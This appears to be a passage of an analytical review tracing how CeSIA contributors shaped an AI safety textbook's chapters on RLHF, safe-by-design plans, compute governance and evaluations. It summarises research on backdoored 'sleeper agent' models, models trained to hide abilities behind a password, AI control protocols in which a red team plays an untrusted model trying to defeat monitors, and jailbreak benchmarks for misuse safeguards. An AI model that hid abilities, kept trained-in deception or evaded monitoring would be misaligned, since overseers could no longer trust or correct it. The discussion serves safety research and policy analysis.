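Grey and Segerie's specification chapter covers much the same ground as the paper. Grey and colleagues describe the chapter as explaining RLHF and related methods, whose limitations lead into the next two chapters, on generalization and scalable oversight. Those subjects correspond to two of the main problems the paper covers, models that behave differently after training and people who can't judge the models' work. But this line of argument was common by December 2023, the chapter's date, so Grey, who is listed first, could have arrived at it without Segerie.

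The connection is easier to see in the strategies chapter, where CeSIA cites Segerie, misspelled "Segrie", for the claim that RLHF and its variants are fragile, and the Casper paper for the claim that they are insufficient on their own. CeSIA then makes the stronger claim that if a model became deceptive during training, methods such as RLHF could not remove the deception, and that the "sleeper agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues had verified this. The researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. This shows that deception can survive such training, but not that it always would or that ordinary training produces it.

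Segerie raised another objection to RLHF in his interpretability essay. He argued that people tend to prefer AI systems that act on their own initiative, so training on human preferences will produce such systems even if researchers can see exactly what is happening inside them.

### Safe-by-design plans

At the end of the essay, Segerie wrote that people should build AI that is safe by design, rather than build powerful and dangerous AI systems and then try to align them. Ngo replied that the way to make AI safe by design is to understand what goes on inside neural networks. Segerie was also interested in plans that might not need this understanding, and he helped write about two of them.

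In 2023 Segerie and a co-author, Kolly, published *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a long explanation of a plan by David Dalrymple, known as davidad. The strategies chapter summarises the plan in three steps. Future language models would write a highly realistic simulation of the world, people would define safety constraints for it, and developers would train an AI in the simulation and use formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, to make sure that the AI never broke the constraints. Dalrymple now directs a research programme based on these ideas at ARIA, a British government research agency, and makes the case for it in *Safeguarded AI*.

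*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a wider family of such approaches. They combine a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. A proof applies only to the model of the world, so if the model leaves out something important, an AI could satisfy the proof and still do harm. The strategies chapter says that a detailed simulation would be hard to build, but it doesn't explain that the guarantee depends on the simulation being accurate.

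The other plan is constructability, which Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon proposed in *Constructability: Plainly-coded AGIs may be feasible in the near future*, posted on 27 April 2024. They suggest having AI systems write an advanced AI as ordinary program code, which people could read and check, instead of training one large neural network that nobody understands. For this to work, plain code would have to match trained networks at tasks such as recognising images, where networks have been far more successful, and people would have to be able to review a very large amount of code.

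The strategies chapter gives Dalrymple's plan an entry of about 110 words, a link to Segerie and Kolly's explanation, and a closing quotation in which they dream of launching aligned AI the way people launched the International Space Station. It doesn't mention constructability, although Segerie put the strategies text on LessWrong less than two weeks after proposing the idea. He may have finished this part of the chapter by then, or thought the idea too new for a textbook.

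He does mention four rival plans. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal, under which computer chips would run only programs that come with a proof of safety, gets about half as much space as Dalrymple's. The other three, including cognitive emulation, get a sentence or less each. CeSIA says that all these plans are far from complete, would make AI more expensive to develop and would need international cooperation.

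But the chapter is less critical of the safe-by-design plans than of OpenAI's former plan to have AI systems do alignment research. It cites six critics of OpenAI's plan and discusses what the company had overlooked. It cites no critics of the safe-by-design plans and doesn't give the case against Dalrymple's, which it says would be "a true solution to alignment" if it worked.

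## Contributors' work in the governance and evaluations chapters

Several contributors have worked outside the book on the subjects of its governance and evaluations chapters. Charles Martinet has written about government institutes for AI safety, and Segerie has campaigned for international limits on AI. The two advisers, Vincent Corruble and Fabien Roger, have both researched ways of catching harmful behaviour by AI systems or the people who use them. This work mostly overlaps with the chapters in subject rather than wording, a looser connection than the copied passages in Segerie's strategies chapter.

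### The case for regulating computing power

In version 2 of the governance chapter, Martinet, Grey and Cizem first describe how governments usually regulate technology. Regulators can generally foresee what a product is for, influence how companies develop it and set rules for each use, as they do with drug trials. The authors argue that AI breaks these assumptions and creates three problems.

The problem of unexpected capabilities is that models gain abilities nobody planned, such as GPT-3's basic arithmetic, so tests before release can miss a danger. The deployment safety problem begins after release, when people put a model to new uses and find ways around its safeguards. Proliferation is a problem because a trained model is a file of numbers that thieves can copy and employees can leak. Competitors can also reproduce much of its ability by training their own model on its answers.

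All this favours acting early, before there is a dangerous model to copy. The authors set three tests for choosing what to regulate. Officials must be able to measure it and have a practical way to control it, and it must make a real difference to what AI systems can do. Rules about user interfaces, for example, might be easy to enforce but would fail the last test.

Computing power passes all three tests. Training one of the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips and often hundreds of megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide, and officials can count the arithmetic operations involved. Only a few companies control the chip supply. Nvidia has about 80% of the market for training chips, TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. Without enough chips, nobody can train such a model, however good their algorithms. Training data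 also shapes what a model can do, but it is hard to measure and almost impossible to control once people have copied it.

The authors suggest that cloud companies should verify who is renting large amounts of computing power, much as banks check their customers, and report suspicious use. Chips could eventually have built-in controls, such as tamper-resistant logs. Some governments have already set thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶. The authors describe the US order as still in force in the main text of the working draft, but note in an appendix that it was revoked.

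They acknowledge that this approach has limits. A fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide to ability as algorithms improve. For example, Llama-3 8B outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B. A model specialised in biology could be dangerous well below the threshold. Developers may also learn to spread training over many sites, which would make it harder to detect. They conclude that thresholds, the measure they discuss most fully, should mainly serve as a first screen to pick out models for closer examination.

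The governance chapter covers companies first, then governments and international bodies. Companies see new abilities first and can act fastest. By March 2025, twelve had published frontier safety frameworks, policies that define which abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do if a model reaches them. Most include a promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready. But the frameworks are voluntary, and competition gives companies a reason to weaken them.

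Governments can make rules binding. The authors discuss safety standards, independent inspection and licences. To get a licence, a developer would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. But a developer can avoid national rules by moving to a country with laxer ones. The authors also list seven jobs that international institutions could do, including writing scientific reports, enforcing rules and responding to emergencies.

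The authors call traditional non-proliferation methods "nearly useless" for AI, but they also recommend export controls on chips. These positions are compatible only if the controls are meant to delay the training of new models. They would do little about a model already in circulation.

### What version 2 changed

Martinet's December 2024 version already contained most of this framework, including the three problems, the three tests and the order of the levels. Both versions draw heavily on *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. The three problems come from that paper, as does the division of national regulation into standards, visibility for regulators and compliance.

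| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | In the main text, marked as skippable | In an appendix |
| Company safety policies | Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in detail | Features common to most companies' policies |
| AI used only inside a company | No separate discussion | Discussed as a gap in oversight |
| National rules | EU and US rules in the main text | Types of national strategy in the main text, with the EU, US and China in an appendix |
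| Coordinated pausing by companies | Its own section, with objections | Dropped |
| International restrictions on AI development | Three sections, with objections | Mostly dropped |
| Limits of governance | Spread across topics | Its own section as well |

The new discussion of internal use fills a gap. Companies usually run their most advanced systems themselves before releasing them, often with less scrutiny, and could use them to speed up AI research. Rules that apply only at release would not cover this use. The section on limits is also useful, particularly on the shortage of people who understand both AI and regulation.

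The main material lost since version 1 is the debate over slowing AI down. In that version, Martinet explained a proposal for companies to pause together when one of them found a dangerous ability. He asked who would decide what counted as dangerous and whether such an agreement might break competition law. He also described MAGIC, a plan to ban the most advanced AI development everywhere except at a single multinational facility. He objected that countries would be very reluctant to give up their own programmes and that the facility would concentrate power. On export controls, he gave the example of US satellite technology. After the United States restricted exports in the 1990s, its market share fell from 73% to 25% in a decade, while China developed its own industry faster.

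Version 2 omits all of that. Instead, a single bullet point proposes an international body with the power to order emergency pauses, backed by restrictions on chips and cloud services. The authors give no objections there, though the ones in version 1 would apply just as well. They still cite the paper that proposed MAGIC, but only for the point that one country's rules can't stop developers elsewhere.

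Some of the many new references are wrong, at least in the working draft. Three citations to "Shevlane et al., 2023" link to a 2025 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft also cites "Casper et al., 2024" for a passage about how far regulation had fallen behind AI by 2024, but the link leads to the RLHF paper that Segerie co-wrote, which came out in July 2023 and could not have described regulation in 2024. This citation is probably a mistake, but a reader tracing Segerie's influence through the references could easily take it for an example of that influence.

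### Martinet's policy writing and Segerie's red lines campaign

Martinet drew on his own work for the national part of version 1. In 2024 he and Alexandre Variengien wrote an article for the OECD's AI policy site about AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems. CeSIA's *National Governance*, the section of the chapter that covers the institutes, reuses a map from the article. It lists the institutes' jobs as testing AI systems, doing basic safety research and exchanging information. The two difficulties it mentions are countries' unequal ability to attract experts and the risk of exposing commercial or national secrets when sharing test results.

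The map is clear evidence of a link to Martinet's own writing, but the three jobs are not, because Britain's institute had described its role in the same way when it launched in 2023. Version 2 credits a map to the same article, with the two names in the opposite order, and counts at least twelve national institutes. It leaves out most of version 1's material on the institutes' work and its difficulties, so it has less on a subject that Martinet had written about separately.

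Su Cizem's views are much harder to find in the chapter, because it cites nothing by Cizem and doesn't mark who wrote which passages.

Segerie's views are easier to compare. In September 2025, CeSIA launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society, a policy non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Corruble is a research fellow. The signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do or be used for, and on how to enforce those limits. Roger signed the call and helped promote it.

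The governance authors and the campaign agree that voluntary promises are not enough and that some limits must be international. In version 2, Martinet, Grey and Cizem propose emergency pauses "when red-lines are crossed", but they don't say where the lines should be or set a deadline. A red line is a ban, whereas under their more detailed proposals a model that passes a computing threshold gets closer scrutiny and may still go on sale.

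The chapter's idea probably didn't come from the campaign's public launch. Most of the draft seems to date from between May and August 2025, since it covers an OpenAI announcement made in May and describes EU duties that began on 2 August as upcoming. Segerie, whom the authors thank, could have suggested the phrase before the launch, but it was already common in AI policy.

### How the evaluations scheme works

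Thresholds, licences and red lines depend on someone being able to tell when a model is dangerous. Grey and Segerie address this in the evaluations chapter, which they reissued as a research paper in May 2025. They begin with benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models, and show how quickly these go out of date. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, appeared in late 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. A few months later, OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2%.

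High scores are also weak evidence of safety, so Grey and Segerie propose a broader scheme that sorts evaluations by what they measure, how they measure it and how the results affect decisions.

An evaluation can measure one of three properties:

- **Capability** is what a model can do when testers push it as far as they can.
- **Propensity** is what it tends to do by default.
- **Control** is whether safeguards hold up against the model itself.

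Deception comes under both capability and propensity, because a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to do so.

The methods are either behavioural or internal. Behavioural methods study a model's outputs, for instance by looking for prompts that make it misbehave or by training it further to bring out hidden abilities. Internal methods examine the activity inside the network. They may help explain why a model behaved as it did, which is often unclear from its outputs alone.

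A company might want to know whether a new model could help criminals break into computer networks. To test capability, it could give the model hacking tools, train it on similar tasks and let it make many attempts on a simulated network. To test propensity, it could assign the model a routine maintenance job that would go faster if the model broke into another account, and count how often it does so without being asked. A control test would have the model try to get an attack past the company's monitoring system. Researchers could also look inside the model for signs that it recognised the simulation as a test.

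The company would then use the results to apply a policy such as Anthropic's, whose safety levels require stronger precautions as models become more dangerous. If the model broke into the simulated network, the company might have to improve its security before continuing. A good result in the control test could support using the model under supervision, even if the model had done badly on propensity.

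The scheme is clear and practical, but one of its central claims is too strong. Grey and Segerie write that capability evaluations establish "upper bounds" on what a model can do, but later in the same introduction they say, correctly, that no evaluation can prove that an ability is absent. If a model breaks into the network, testers know it can do at least that much. If it fails, they may have used the wrong tools or prompts, or the model may have failed on purpose. Better testing makes a failure more informative but doesn't establish an upper bound.

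### BELLS and the detection of misuse

Segerie had worked on a related problem before the evaluations chapter appeared. In *BELLS* (2024), Diego Dorn, Variengien, Segerie and Corruble proposed a set of benchmarks for safeguards, which are separate programs that monitor a language model's inputs and outputs. One kind of test would compare safeguards on well-known failures, another would use failures new to the safeguards, and a third would cover more complex systems, such as AI agents. They built the first test of the third kind from text-based games in which an agent can behave unethically to reach its goals.

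Hadrien Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn used the BELLS name again for a larger benchmark in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025). They tested commercial safeguards on harmless, borderline and harmful requests across 11 categories of harm. Some requests were direct and others used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's restrictions. Specialised safeguards recognised some familiar jailbreaks but sometimes caught almost none of the harmful questions asked directly. Asking a general-purpose language model whether a request was harmful worked much better.

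Even so, the general-purpose models often answered requests that they had themselves classified as harmful. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 did this in up to 30% of cases, and Mistral Large in more than half. The authors concluded that detecting varied kinds of misuse requires broad ability, and that adding a simple check before a model answers could help. These failure rates apply to products from early 2025.

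This research fits only partly into the evaluations scheme. Like a control evaluation, BELLS tests the safeguard as well as the model it protects. But the 2025 benchmark is mostly about people who misuse a model, while control is about a model that may be working against its developers. A safeguard could be good at detecting requests for help with a bomb and still miss a subtle flaw a model had hidden in a company's code.

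The 2025 paper came out in July, two months after Grey and Segerie published their review, so the review can't have drawn on the published version. The 2024 paper was available, but the review's abstract, introduction and table of contents don't mention BELLS, and the scheme doesn't depend on it. Corruble, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, isn't among the people thanked in the evaluations chapter. The main connection is that Segerie worked on both BELLS and the review.

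### Roger's research on control

Roger's research is much closer to the chapter's control category. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Roger helped establish the field with *AI Control* (2023). They asked how a company could safely use a capable model it didn't trust, and studied methods such as having a weaker, trusted model check the untrusted one's work. To test a method, researchers play the part of the untrusted model and try to defeat the safeguards. The evaluations chapter's definition of control follows the same idea.

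The misuse-detection results suggest a possible difficulty in using one model to monitor another. If spotting harmful behaviour requires broad ability, a weaker monitor may miss what a stronger model is doing, but a more capable monitor may be harder to trust. The 2025 paper didn't test this, since its safeguards were designed to detect harmful requests from users.

Roger has also studied models that researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples was often enough to make the models show the ability without the password. This supports the chapter's use of further training to uncover hidden abilities, though they might be harder to uncover in a model that hid them without being trained to.

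Grey and Segerie thank Roger in the chapter, but that doesn't show he shaped its treatment of control. By January 2025 the approach was well known in AI safety, and they could have learned about it from his published work.
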